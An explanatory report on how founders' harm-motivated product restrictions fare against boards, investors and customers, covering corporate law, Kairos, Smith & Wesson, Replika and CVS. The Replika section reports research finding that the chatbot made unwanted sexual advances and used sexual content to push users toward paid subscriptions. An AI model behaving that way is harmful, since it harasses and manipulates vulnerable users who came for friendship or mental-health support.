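# What happens to safety-minded founders inside companies that must sell the technology

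## What counts as holding back a product, and who can overrule it

Technology companies sometimes hold back a product, or part of one, because a founder or executive fears the harm it could do. This costs them money, since customers they turn away may buy from a rival. Investors notice the lost sales, and eventually someone with power over the company asks why. Founders in many industries have faced that question, and AI companies now face it on a very large scale. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has pledged to pursue the long-term benefit of humanity. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that a stock market listing would test that pledge against the pressure to deliver profits.

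Each case has three separate outcomes: what happens to the founder's influence, to the company, and to the limit on the product. A founder may lose the job even though the company keeps the limit, or may stay on by agreeing to drop it.

In this report, a restriction is a specific limit that a company puts on what it makes, whom it sells to or how customers may use the product, because it fears harm. Limits set for other reasons don't count, such as a fashion house limiting handbag production to keep prices up or a drug company obeying a regulator's ban. Restraint means setting and keeping restrictions that cost the company money, so a company that keeps a restriction for years shows no restraint if nobody wanted to buy the product anyway. Commercial pressure means the loss of money, customers, staff or market position that a restriction causes, and the people who act on that loss.

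A company can restrict a product in four ways. It can refuse to sell to a class of buyer. In June 2020, Microsoft said it would not sell face-recognition software to US police departments until a national law governed the technology. It can leave out a feature. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models once answered almost any question, even a dangerous one, but Ortutay says they have become much more cautious. It can delay or withhold a release. OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 but kept back the full version until that November, citing the risk of misuse. Or it can sell the product but forbid some uses by contract. Boston Dynamics requires buyers of its four-legged robot Spot to agree not to use it to harm or intimidate people.

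These restraints can end or fail in quite different ways. A delay ends unless someone renews it. A product team can restore a missing feature without announcing it. A contractual ban binds only customers the company can monitor and is willing to cut off, and those may be its best customers.

### Who runs an American company

Stockholders of a US company elect its directors, who govern it together as a board. In Delaware, where a large share of big American companies are incorporated, the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* places a corporation's business and affairs under the board's direction, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The board then chooses the officers, including the chief executive. Under the Delaware Code's *Officers; titles, duties, selection, term; failure to elect; vacancies* (2023), the bylaws or a board resolution set the officers' titles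 and duties, and officers serve until they resign or the company replaces or removes them.

A founder who is chief executive has only the authority that the board leaves to the chief executive. "Founder" is not a legal office. A restriction that the founder announced publicly is legally an ordinary company policy, and the board can lift it at its next meeting.

A founder can own control of a company, meaning the power to elect or remove most of its directors. Henry Ford held 58 percent of the Ford Motor Company, and the Michigan Supreme Court observed in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919) that "no board of directors can be elected whom he does not favor." One of his directors held a single share, assigned to him so that he would qualify for the seat. Voting power can also be separate from financial interest. Anthropic has issued a special share that pays nothing but whose holder helps choose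 the company's directors, and a nonprofit appoints OpenAI's directors.

Investors who lack control often bargain for vetoes. They write these into contracts with the company, which the Delaware Code expressly lets it make with current or prospective stockholders, and the vetoes can cover many decisions. MPower Financing, which lends to international students, ran short of cash in early 2025 and turned to two of its existing lenders. In return for a rescue, the two funds got the right to appoint seven directors between them, and MPower agreed not to issue stock, borrow, merge, change the size of its board or file for bankruptcy without the written consent of both. According to Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, the same clause covers hiring and firing management employees. A chief executive under terms like these could keep the title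 and still be unable to appoint a head of safety whom the investors did not want.

### How far directors may give up profit

Even if the board agrees with the founder and wants to keep a costly restriction, the law limits its reasons for doing so. On paper, directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must pursue the company's long-run value for its stockholders, and may look after workers, customers or the public only as a means to that end.

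In practice, courts rarely examine whether holding back a product serves stockholders. Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company, and lets the decision stand if it has any rational business purpose. To overcome this presumption, a stockholder must show, for example, that most of the directors had a personal interest in the decision, failed to inform themselves or acted in bad faith. In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, Chandler (2010) wrote that courts will not question a rational judgment that charitable gifts, higher pay or a particular company culture will eventually benefit stockholders. A board that refuses to sell to the police and cites lawsuits, reputation or recruitment is therefore legally safe, even if its financial analysis is weak.

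The trouble starts when the person in charge gives up profit and says so, as happened in the two best-known American cases. Neither involved a restriction in the strict sense, since Ford wanted cheaper cars and more jobs, and craigslist declined to charge for most of its advertisements. But the cases define the limits of the business judgment rule.

By the summer of 1916 the Ford Motor Company had made about $60 million in a year and held more than $52 million in cash. It had stopped paying the large special dividends of earlier years and paid only regular dividends of $1.2 million a year. Henry Ford planned to spend the money on a vast new plant and to cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, although the company could sell every car it made at the old price. The judges estimated that the price cut would cost the company at least $48 million. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of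 the shares, sued. Ford could have defended these decisions as a plan for growth, but his testimony left the judges with the impression that he thought the company had made too much money and ought to share it with the public.

The Michigan Supreme Court said that a company like Ford's exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders," and that directors may choose how to pursue that purpose but may not change it. It upheld the trial court's order to pay a large dividend but reversed the order that would have stopped the expansion, noting that "the judges are not business experts." The directors kept control over wages, prices and factories.

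Lawyers still argue over how binding the famous sentence is. The law professor Lynn Stout called it an offhand remark and urged colleagues to stop teaching the case. Stephen Bainbridge replied on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, in *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (2022), that the judges had to find that the board had abused its discretion before they could order a dividend, so the sentence was part of the reasoning that decided the case. He seems right, but this matters less for restrictions than one might think. The closest thing to a restriction in the dispute was the price cut, a decision about the product that cost the company tens of millions of dollars. The court let that decision stand and intervened over the company's idle cash.

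Ford also may not have been acting out of generosity. Roe (2021), in *Dodge v. Ford*, argues that he had a business reason he could not state in public. The assembly line had given him about ninety percent of the relevant market. High wages kept his workers on the line and out of the unions, and the new plant would make his position even safer, but saying so in court would have annoyed workers and car buyers. Ford later bought out all the minority stockholders for $106 million, including $25 million for the Dodges' shares, which left no minority stockholder to sue him. Roe argues more broadly that a firm with monopoly profits can afford to spend on other people's interests, while firms in competitive markets mostly cannot.

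The craigslist case came ninety years later. Craig Newmark had started the classified-advertising site as an email list, and he and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, ran it largely as a community service. It charged only for job postings in certain cities and for apartment listings in New York. In 2002 a third stockholder, Phillip Knowlton, began demanding that it charge for more. When the other two resisted, he sold his 28.4 percent stake to eBay in August 2004. eBay paid $32 million, of which Newmark and Buckmaster each received $8 million.

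The contract allowed eBay to launch a competing site if it gave up its vetoes over craigslist's affairs, and eBay did so in June 2007. On New Year's Day 2008, Newmark and Buckmaster, acting as directors, responded with three measures. They adopted a rights plan, or "poison pill," which kept eBay from buying more shares and made it hard for eBay to sell its existing stake as a single block. They offered new shares to any stockholder who gave craigslist a right of first refusal over their existing shares. Newmark and Buckmaster accepted the offer, eBay declined, and eBay's stake fell to 24.9 percent. They also staggered the board elections, so that eBay could no longer count on electing one of the three directors.

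After a nine-day trial, Chandler, the judge, cancelled the pill and the share offer but let the staggered board stand. The business judgment rule required only a rational business purpose for the staggered board, and keeping a competitor out of confidential board discussions was one. The pill had to meet a stricter test, because directors who build defences may be protecting themselves. They must show a real threat and a reasonable response to it. The two men said they were protecting craigslist's public-service culture from whoever might one day buy their heirs' shares. Chandler did not believe them and found that they had wanted to punish eBay. He added that the argument would have failed in any event, since a for-profit company with outside stockholders cannot defend a policy of openly declining to maximize its value for them.

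The judgment defeated Newmark and Buckmaster's attempt to bind craigslist's future owners, but it did not make the company charge anyone more, and the policy of putting service before profit survived. The two men still held over seventy percent of the shares, and Chandler noted that they could preserve the culture for as long as they kept their majority. In June 2015 eBay sold its stake back to craigslist, as Rao (2015) reported in *eBay sells a coveted prize back to Craigslist, ending long legal tussle*.

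A founder with control can keep almost any restriction in place, as long as nobody insists in court that stockholders come second. Every company lawyer therefore has a reason to recommend describing acts of conscience as good business. Roe quotes another scholar's view that today's chief executives are "better coached and more willing to dissemble" than Ford was. The reasons a founder gives for a restriction are thus weak evidence of whether the motive was conscience or profit.

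Founders without control also have to worry about a sale. When an ordinary Delaware company sells control of itself, its directors must seek the best price reasonably available, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was so high that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate.

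### What a public benefit corporation changes

Since 2013, Delaware has also offered the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024), its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI both have this form. Their boards can keep a costly restriction for the public's sake without having to claim that it is profitable.

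Very few people can enforce the balancing duty. The Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) requires plaintiffs suing over the balancing to own together at least 2 percent of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need 2 percent or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. In a private company worth $10 billion, plaintiffs would need $200 million of stock, but once it lists, $2 million is enough.

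Members of the public cannot bring such a suit unless they become stockholders. The Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2018) already provided that directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Someone injured by a product may still have an ordinary claim for the injury, but cannot sue on the ground that the board weighed profit too heavily when it decided to sell. They may not learn how the board weighed profit, because the company has to report on its progress only to stockholders, and only every two years, as Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* explains. Investors who meet the threshold for suing may well be suing for more profit.

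The MPower rescue produced the first ruling on how the best-price rule applies to public benefit corporations. The deal would raise the lenders' stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent, at $2.25 a share, when investors had paid $15.50 in 2021. Holders of more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote, but a committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one. In July 2026 Cook dismissed the resulting suit, holding that directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty to put price above everything else when control changes hands. He left open whether courts should still examine such sales more closely than everyday decisions. A statutory safe harbour protected the committee's decision because it was informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. The plaintiffs had complained only about the search for a better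 price, and had not alleged that the directors ignored students or the company's mission.

The ruling helps a board that wants to drop a restriction as much as one that wants to turn down a rich buyer to keep it. The corporate form gives directors more freedom, and how they use it depends on who elects them. In the case that established this freedom, the directors used it to hand control to the company's lenders over the objections of most stockholders.

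### Which cases come to light

A case is useful for comparison when the record shows who set or defended the restriction, exactly what it ruled out, who pushed against it, and what the outcome was. Most of this information comes from court files, regulatory filings, company announcements and news reports, so the selection favours large American companies and people who quarrelled in public.

craigslist is a good example of the problem. It published no accounts and kept its business data to itself. Outsiders know about Knowlton's campaign, the $8 million payments and the private emails because eBay sued, and the trial brought out more than a thousand exhibits. Had Newmark and Buckmaster quietly given in to Knowlton in 2003, there would be no case to read, only a website that charged for more of its listings. Even the end of the story is half hidden, since the settlement of 2015 was confidential.

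So the count largely leaves out two kinds of outcome. Some are successes, where a company never built the dangerous feature and nobody outside heard of the idea. Others are private concessions, where a founder dropped a restriction before announcing it or an investor made its removal a condition of funding. Leaving these out skews the count in opposite directions, and nobody knows which group is larger.

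Suppose companies set a hundred restrictions, twenty lead to an open fight, and fifteen of those twenty fail. An observer who sees only the open fights would calculate a failure rate of 75 percent. If sixty of the other eighty restrictions held and twenty failed privately, the true rate would be 35 percent. If ten held and seventy failed, it would be 85 percent. The public record would be the same in both cases, so open fights are good evidence of how restrictions fail and who has the power to end them, but not of how often they fail.

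## How founders lose control to investors and boards

A founder who starts a company alone owns all of it, and nobody else inside the company can overrule a restriction the founder sets. Both change as the company issues shares to staff and investors. Suppose the founder sets aside 10 percent of the company for staff, then raises money three times, each time issuing enough new shares to give the new investors 20 percent. Each round shrinks everyone else's stake by a fifth, so after n rounds the founder owns 90 × 0.8ⁿ percent, or about 46 percent after three.

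| Stage | Founder | Staff | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares set aside for staff | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| After the first round | 72.0% | 8.0% | 20.0% |
| After the second round | 57.6% | 6.4% | 36.0% |
| After the third round | 46.1% | 5.1% | 48.8% |

After the third round, neither the founder nor the investors have a majority, and the staff could decide a vote between them. Two founders who split the company equally would each own less than half from the first day. Some founders keep shares with extra votes to avoid losing their majority, if investors will accept them.

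A costly restriction can speed up the dilution, because a company that turns customers away needs more money from investors. A fourth round on the same terms would cut the founder's stake to 36.9 percent. *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) found that investors got less control when startups needed less money. After Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, startups in the industries that benefited most needed less money up front for hardware. Investors became significantly less likely to control those startups' boards than the boards of other startups.

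### Board seats and vetoes

Founders often lose control of the board well before they lose their majority of the shares. Investors usually buy a separate class of stock, whose terms let them elect a fixed number of directors even if their stake is small. Ewens and Malenko used regulatory filings and a commercial database to reconstruct the boards of 7,780 venture-backed startups between 2002 and 2017. At the first financing, founders and other executives held most of the seats in only 47 percent of companies. After the second, the median board had two executives, two investors and one independent director with ties to neither side. By the fourth, investors had a majority in 62 percent of companies.

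The founder in the table still owns 57.6 percent of the company after the second round. But on the median board, that founder and a fellow executive have two of the five votes, so if the investors want to drop a restriction and the executives object, the independent director decides. Ewens and Malenko argue that both sides accept an independent director because each fears what the other would do with a majority. They found that independent directors held the deciding vote more often when a first-round investor had a record of replacing chief executives.

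Lew Cirne, who founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997, gave up three of his five board seats over two rounds of funding. The new directors promptly decided to replace him with someone who had more business experience, according to *For Startups Giving Up Control Is Key to Creating Value* in strategy+business. CA, a larger software company, eventually bought Wily for $375 million, and Cirne admitted that he could not have got nearly as much himself.

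Vetoes like those MPower's lenders obtained give an investor less power than a board majority, since the investor cannot use them to dismiss the founder or order the sale of a product. But if the company is nearly out of cash, the investor can veto new funding until the founder lifts a restriction.

Founders' bargaining position has improved since the early 2000s. Among companies that first raised venture money in 2003, investors controlled 60 percent of boards after the second round, compared with only about 25 percent among those that first raised it in 2013. Ewens and Malenko link this to the growing supply of private capital, which lets founders choose among investors. A founder with several offers can insist on keeping control of the board, but loses that leverage if the company does badly and the offers stop.

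### How often boards replace founders

The best-known figures on founders losing the top job come from *The Founder's Dilemma* (Wasserman, 2011), which analysed 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. By the time the companies were three years old, half of the founders were no longer chief executive. In year four only 40 percent still had the job, and fewer than a quarter led their companies' stock market listings.

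Most of these founders did not want to go. According to Wasserman's later book, as quoted in Entrepreneur magazine, boards fired 73 percent of the founders who lost the job, and 27 percent left voluntarily. In the same data, more than half of founders had lost the job by the third round of financing, which is also when the founder in the table drops below half of the shares. *The transition from founder to CEO* (van Dijk, 2018) repeats a common but less clear claim that investors force four out of five entrepreneurs to step down, which sounds like a share of all founders.

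In an earlier paper, *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (2003), Wasserman used the histories of 202 Internet companies to test how the rate of succession changed after particular events. The two most important events in his theory were finishing the product and raising a round of outside money. Both are successes, but as Wasserman (2012) wrote in *When Founders are Replaced*, "your success will breed your demise." A finished product needs managers who can sell it, and new investors bring new votes.

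Later research supports part of this. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* (Chen, 2021) examined 4,172 Danish start-ups and found that founder-CEOs were most likely to be replaced at the best- and worst-performing companies. Companies that replaced their founder were much more likely to fail afterwards, but those that survived grew considerably faster.

That leaves open whether replacing the founder helps or whether boards do it when a company is already in trouble. Ewens and Marx, in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, tried to separate the two using changes to non-compete law in 14 American states between 1995 and 2016. Non-compete agreements stop employees from joining rivals, so the changes affected how easily startups could hire an outside executive but were unrelated to how well any particular startup was doing. In a simple comparison, companies that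 replaced their founders did worse. When Ewens and Marx used the legal changes to isolate the effect of replacement, they found that it improved performance.

Investors also seem to pay more for companies whose founders have given up power. Wasserman (2015), in *The throne vs. the kingdom*, treated control of the board and the chief executive's job as separate levels of founder control, and found that each level a founder kept was associated with a valuation 17.1 to 22.0 percent lower. This may partly be because investors insist most on founders giving up power in the companies they value most.

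These researchers counted founders replaced for any reason, including poor sales, illness, boredom and quarrels between founders, and did not set out to measure disputes over harm. Their figures show how insecure the job is for any founder with outside investors, even before a dispute over a restriction the founder has imposed. Individual cases are also hard to interpret. If replacing a founder often improves results, a board that wants to remove a restriction can give a plausible business reason, and a founder dismissed for poor management can say the restriction was the real cause.

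### Kairos and the police

Brian Brackeen founded Kairos, a facial-recognition company in Miami, in 2012. By June 2018 it did not supply governments or their contractors, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Biometric Update summarised in *Kairos refuses contract to provide Axon with facial recognition system*. Axon makes body cameras for police. In *CEO of facial-recognition company calls police use "irresponsible"*, Brackeen told Axios that he had also turned down several police departments and the CIA's venture capital arm. His main objection was that the databases behind most facial recognition held too few black and brown faces for the results to be accurate. Axios noted that Kairos was selling digital tokens to raise money at the time and so could benefit from publicity. Brackeen said the timing was a coincidence.

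Brackeen had hoped the token sale would raise about $30 million. By his account, reported in Biometric Update's *Kairos founder fires back at alleged corporate coup leaders*, Kairos raised $13 million but had to return it because of problems with the legal documents. By the time it tried again, the cryptocurrency market had crashed, and it raised $6 million. In August the money began to run out. In September, Brackeen was presenting to possible investors in Singapore when he lost access to his company email. He said the board met without inviting him and fired him by voicemail on the day he got back.

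Kairos's chairman, Steve O'Hara, said only that it "felt like now was the right time for leadership change," according to Biometric Update's *Kairos replaces founder Brian Brackeen as CEO* (2018). Melissa Doval, finance chief since June, became interim chief executive. In October the company sued Brackeen, alleging that he had charged it for about $60,000 of personal expenses, and his termination letter accused him of misleading investors about revenue and fundraising, according to Biometric Update's *Kairos sues founder Brian Brackeen and says company nearly broke*. Brackeen denied this, but conceded that between $3,500 and $4,500 of the spending might fall into a "grey area."

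The Kairos founder then countersued for $10 million. Biometric Update's *Kairos founder alleges pressure to sell facial recognition to law enforcement* reports his claim that O'Hara had pressed him to change his position on police sales. O'Hara replied that he knew of no attempt to sell to police, and that the company had no plans to do so until it resolved the problems of bias and privacy.

The claim that Brackeen was pressured to sell to police rests mostly on his own word. Doval gave it some support shortly after the dismissal, when an interviewer asked her about police sales and she declined to commit to his policy. But Biometric Update's account of his open letter to shareholders, written before the countersuit, covers money, office attendance and board procedure, and includes nothing about such pressure. The cash shortage alone could explain the dismissal, though both explanations could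 be true, since a company that cannot pay its staff has a strong reason to reconsider customers it has turned away.

Brackeen still owned shares, and he hoped stockholders would vote to reinstate him and remove the board. An investor had offered him $3.5 million on the condition that he return as chief executive and the directors resign. Meanwhile the company sold $500,000 of new stock at a valuation of $1.5 million, down from an earlier $120 million on paper. Biometric Update reported that this cut Brackeen's stake by 90 percent. Those two sums alone would imply a cut of only a quarter to a third, so either the sale had other terms or one of the figures is wrong. The sale also required that the board consist of O'Hara, Doval and one other director. The ordinary dilution in the table takes years, but a board in an emergency can use a single transaction to dilute a founder it has already dismissed.

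### What happened to the restriction

In February 2019 E. Jay Saunders, a former telecoms executive, invested $4 million and became executive chairman, and Doval became permanent chief executive. Brackeen had been out for almost five months, and the new leadership could have dropped his policy of refusing police clients. Unusually, the policy outlasted his time in charge, and Kairos was still turning police clients down "for now," according to the Miami Herald's *After CEO shakeup, Miami tech company seeks new image as facial recognition leader* (2019).

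It was not clear that Kairos could afford this. Doval said that 117 products used the company's technology, at monthly fees of $99 to $499. Even at the top rate for every product, the fees would total about $700,000 a year, not counting licences for the version that customers ran on their own computers. Brackeen had projected annual revenue of $8 million.

Kairos probably kept the restriction partly because it had become a selling point. In its announcement of the investment, Kairos (2019) called itself a company "with an ethical approach to identity," and Doval praised its work on uses beyond law enforcement. The lawsuit may also have encouraged Kairos to keep the restriction, because signing a police contract that winter would have seemed to confirm Brackeen's allegation.

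The two sides settled later in 2019 and dropped all their claims, as Biometric Update reported in *Kairos and founder Brain Brackeen settle lawsuits against each other*. Brackeen returned in 2021 to chair the company's scientific advisory board. By then every employee and director involved in the dispute had left. In *Algorithm bias*, its announcement of his return, Kairos said the legal battle had ended in his favour, which is generous given that both sides dropped their claims. He had regained some influence, but as an adviser rather than as chief executive.

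There is no public evidence that Kairos has sold to police, but its stated restriction is now narrower than its 2018 policy of supplying no governments at all. In the undated *Your Questions Answered*, still online in August 2026, Kairos tells customers that it does not sell to governments or law enforcement "for surveillance programs." In *Atlanta's EPP Rollout Shows the Future of Border Control* (2025), the company promoted its technology for border crossings and government service centers. A marketing post does not prove a sale, but Kairos would have had no reason to write it under the original policy.

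Kairos's business has also changed. After Brackeen's return, the company made no public announcements until it launched a service for checking identity documents and selfies, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric liveness detection platform launched by Kairos*. It now lists lenders, gaming and dating sites, hotels and alcohol delivery among its markets. Refusing police surveillance work probably costs Kairos much less now than it did in 2018, so keeping that rule is weak evidence of restraint.

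### An owner with no board

Dong Nguyen, a programmer in Hanoi, made the phone game Flappy Bird by himself and owned it outright, so he could withdraw it without persuading investors or directors. A board with outside investors would probably have wanted a long discussion first. In early 2014 the game reached the top of the download charts and was reportedly earning $50,000 a day from advertising. That February Nguyen announced on Twitter that he would take it down, and he removed it from the app stores about a day later. He told Forbes that it had become addictive and that taking it down was the best solution.

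Nguyen could withdraw Flappy Bird without anyone else's approval because the game cost so little to make that he never needed outside money. Kairos spent the $6 million from its token sale on staff, technology and researchers, and when that ran low, Brackeen had to look for more investors. Nguyen's control was also limited to his own product. People who had already downloaded Flappy Bird could keep playing it, and in 2024 a group with no connection to him announced a new version under the same name, having acquired the trademark from a company that had claimed it.

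## When customers and dealers turn against a restriction

Even a founder who controls the board can't make customers keep buying. A restriction costs a company the sales it turns away. Angry customers can add to that cost by taking the rest of their business elsewhere, and so can shops that stop stocking the brand. Some people may also buy more because they approve. The yearly cost is therefore roughly:

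sales turned away + other sales lost to anger − sales gained from supporters

If a company with $100 million in sales adopts a restriction that rules out $2 million of them, it loses 2 percent of its revenue, provided no other customers object. If customers who account for a quarter of the remaining sales leave in protest, it loses another $24.5 million, about twelve times the sales the restriction rules out. A company can keep a restriction despite a revolt if the sales it rules out are a small share of revenue, if angry customers have no easy substitute for the company's products, or if another group of customers rewards the company for it.

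### Smith & Wesson's agreement

In early 2000 Smith & Wesson, the largest handgun maker in the United States, faced more than thirty lawsuits, many from cities that wanted gun companies to pay the costs of shootings. The federal housing department, HUD, was threatening another on behalf of some 3,200 public housing authorities. Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, a history that draws heavily on the memoir of the housing secretary, Andrew Cuomo, describes the negotiations with the company's chief executive, Ed Shultz. Shultz, who had previously run an office-furniture company, agreed to talk only in absolute secrecy and met officials at airports around the country. The rival gunmaker Glock joined the talks in February but left in early March because its lawyer did not believe in "smart" guns, which fire only for an authorized user.

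The two sides announced a deal on March 17. The White House's *Clinton Administration Reaches Historic Agreement with Smith and Wesson* (2000) lists its main terms. Smith & Wesson would supply external locks with its handguns within 60 days and build locks into the guns within two years. It would spend 2 percent of its firearms revenue on smart-gun technology and include it in all new models within three years. No new gun would accept a magazine holding more than ten rounds.

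The company would supply only dealers who accepted a code of conduct, and would cut off any who sold a disproportionate number of guns later used in crimes. A customer buying several handguns could take one home but would have to wait 14 days for the rest. Dealers could sell at a gun show only if every seller there ran background checks. A five-member commission would oversee the rules, and manufacturers would choose only one of its members.

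The agreement blocked few of Smith & Wesson's own sales. Federal law had banned the manufacture of the larger magazines since 1994, and the company already supplied locks. But according to the White House summary, the agreement also barred authorized dealers from selling semi-automatic assault weapons, which Smith & Wesson did not make. A shop would have had to give up other companies' products to keep one brand of handgun. Hausman wrote in Small Arms Review that about 22,000 retailers stocked the brand.

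Within a month the company backed away from that reading and published an interpretation that applied the dealer rules only to its own guns and described most of the agreement as existing practice. In response, the Violence Policy Center, a gun-control group, called the settlement a sham in a press release, *Smith & Wesson "Clarification" of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000). By then the restriction had already angered gun owners, and gun-control campaigners no longer took it seriously.

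### The boycott and the accounts

The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm condemned the deal within three days as "an act of craven self-interest" in *The Smith & Wesson Sellout* (2000). Gun Owners of America called a boycott the next day. In *Boycott Smith & Wesson?*, the editor of the gun-review magazine Gun Tests described receiving nearly a hundred messages about the company, all hostile. Shultz, a lifelong hunter and NRA member, got death threats at work, according to Quartz's *Smith and Wesson was a leader in gun safety*.

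Quartz also reproduced a message that boycotters passed around. Its writer thought that Smith & Wesson got two-thirds of its business from civilians and could not survive on military sales, and recommended Glock pistols and Taurus revolvers instead. The two-thirds estimate was about right. According to Smith & Wesson's *Form 10-KSB* (2002), American consumers accounted for about 65 percent of the company's firearms sales and law enforcement for about 15 percent.

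The government hoped public buyers would make up for lost customers. The day after the deal, HUD (2000) announced that Cuomo would direct housing authorities to favour gunmakers that adopted the code, and called on mayors to do the same. But there were too few such buyers, as 15 percent of firearms sales came to less than $9 million in the year to April 2002.

The company's audited accounts, attached to Saf-T-Hammer's *Form 8-K* (2001), cover two consecutive years, the first of which ended six weeks after the boycott began. The American sales figures below are total sales minus sales abroad.

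| | Year to April 2000 | Year to April 2001 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales in the US | $95.5m | $55.6m | −42% |
| Sales abroad | $16.4m | $15.1m | −8% |
| Total sales | $112.0m | $70.7m | −37% |
| Gross profit | $30.8m | $7.5m | −76% |

Law-enforcement sales would have had to grow more than fivefold to replace the $40 million lost in the United States. The company's largest customer, probably a wholesaler, bought 17 percent of its output in the first year and 11 percent in the second, a drop from about $19 million to less than $8 million.

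The boycott did not cause the whole decline. Sales had already fallen well below their 1995 record of $150 million, and Americans were buying fewer handguns of every make as crime fell. One of Georgia's biggest gun shops told ABC News, in *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry*, that its sales had dropped about 20 percent in a year. A drop that size across the whole American market would account for about half of the fall in Smith & Wesson's domestic sales. The company's sales held up much better abroad, where few people cared about the agreement, which fits both a boycott and a shrinking American market.

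### What became of Shultz, the company and the agreement

In October 2000 George Colclough, a company vice president, replaced Shultz as president (Associated Press, *Smith & Wesson President Named*, 2000). Smoking Gun describes this as an ouster caused by the boycott. The circumstances were less clear-cut, because Shultz had also been running Murray, a lawnmower maker owned by Smith & Wesson's British parent, Tomkins. Tomkins had just sold Murray, and Shultz stayed on as its president. He told an interviewer in 2021 that he did not regret the agreement.

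Smith & Wesson laid off 125 workers that fall. In May 2001 its owner, Tomkins, sold it for $15 million, having paid $112.5 million in 1987, according to the Associated Press's *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet*. The difference overstates the damage done by the boycott, because the buyer also took on the lawsuits, which an analyst said had lowered the price, and the company still owed Tomkins $30 million after the sale. The buyer, Saf-T-Hammer, was a tiny Arizona company that made trigger locks. Its chief executive planned to put the locks on Smith & Wesson guns, adding about $12 to the cost of each gun, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Start-Up Acquires Smith & Wesson* (2001).

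The agreement never took full effect. By the time of the sale, only Boston had dropped Smith & Wesson from its lawsuit, although Cuomo recalled fifteen cities agreeing to do so. Other gunmakers had broken off talks by May 2000, reportedly hoping that George W. Bush would win the presidency and be more sympathetic. Bush won, and his administration did not enforce the deal. In 2002 the company told investors that it did not consider the agreement legally binding and that HUD had informally confirmed it would not enforce the terms. The company also warned that having to comply could hurt sales, because no competitor was bound by similar terms.

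The new owners went on to sell the kinds of guns Shultz had promised not to sell. HuffPost's *Smith & Wesson Broke Clinton-Era Gun Safety Pledge To Boost Profits* describes how the company won gun owners back with high-capacity pistols and its first assault-style rifle. By 2010 it was selling more than 100,000 of the rifles a year and earning record profits. The company kept its promise to research smart guns longer than most of its other promises, mainly because taxpayers funded the research. In the year to April 2002, a federal research agency reimbursed about $1.3 million of the $1.9 million the company spent developing new products.

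Shultz might have taken a warning from Colt, another old American gunmaker, whose chief executive, Ronald Stewart, had backed a smart gun in the late 1990s and called for national licensing of gun owners. Rose (2016) reported in *How an Idea to Develop a Safer Smart Gun Backfired* that some gun owners boycotted Colt over the research, even though the product would have been optional and Colt, unlike Smith & Wesson, had not agreed to change how dealers sold anything. Stewart retired after about two years in the job. Hausman mentions the licensing controversy but also credits Stewart with completing a restructuring, so the boycott may not have been the reason he left.

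### Replika's users

Gun owners could punish Smith & Wesson by buying a Glock, but no rival could supply users of Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner, with the companion they had spent months talking to. Eugenia Kuyda's company, Luka, launched the app in 2017. Paying subscribers could engage in erotic role-play with their companions until early February 2023, when the company removed the feature and the chatbot began responding to such attempts with "let's change the subject."

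Kuyda described the new filters as a safety measure and told users they were permanent. The change came within days of Italy's data-protection authority ordering the company to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risk to children. Outsiders couldn't tell how much of the decision came from conscience and how much from fear of regulators.

Some users had good reason to want a change. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examined 35,105 negative reviews of Replika in Google's app store and found 800 that described unwanted sexual behaviour by the chatbot. Many of these reviewers had come for friendship or help with their mental health. Some complained that the app used sexual content to push them towards a paid subscription. The 800 are about 2 percent of the negative reviews, but this is not the share of all users affected, because most people never write a review.

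Other users were heartbroken. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) treated the removal as a natural experiment, comparing users' Reddit posts before and after the update. It then used surveys and experiments to test why people had reacted so strongly. According to the paper, roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion, and users reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend. The researchers found that many users felt their companion had become someone else after the update. The more strongly people felt this, the more they mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new one.

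People who post on a forum or answer a survey about their chatbot are probably more attached to it than the average user, so these findings don't show how many customers would have cancelled. They do explain why the company found the restriction so hard to defend. Users objected both to losing a feature and to a change in something they thought of as a person, and some had paid for a year in advance.

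In late March, about seven weeks after the removal, Kuyda announced that anyone who had joined before February 1 could switch back to the earlier version. She acknowledged that the abrupt change had hurt people. New users did not get the option. The company later launched a separate app, Blush, for romantic role-play.

Replika's users got the restriction lifted even though they had no good substitute. Attachment kept some of them from leaving, but it also made them protest harder, and they could still cancel their subscriptions. The company lifted the restriction for customers who had already paid and kept it for people who had never had the feature. Kuyda decided on the partial reversal herself and kept her job. A company that limits new customers first may avoid this kind of revolt, but its existing users still face whatever harm the limit was meant to prevent.

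### CVS and cigarettes

In February 2014 CVS, one of the two largest American drugstore chains, announced that it would stop selling tobacco, and it did so that September. Its chief executive, Larry Merlo, said that selling cigarettes was inconsistent with the company's purpose of improving health. CVS expected to lose about $2 billion in sales a year, including other things that smokers bought on the same trips. That was only 1.6 percent of its 2013 revenue of about $126.8 billion.

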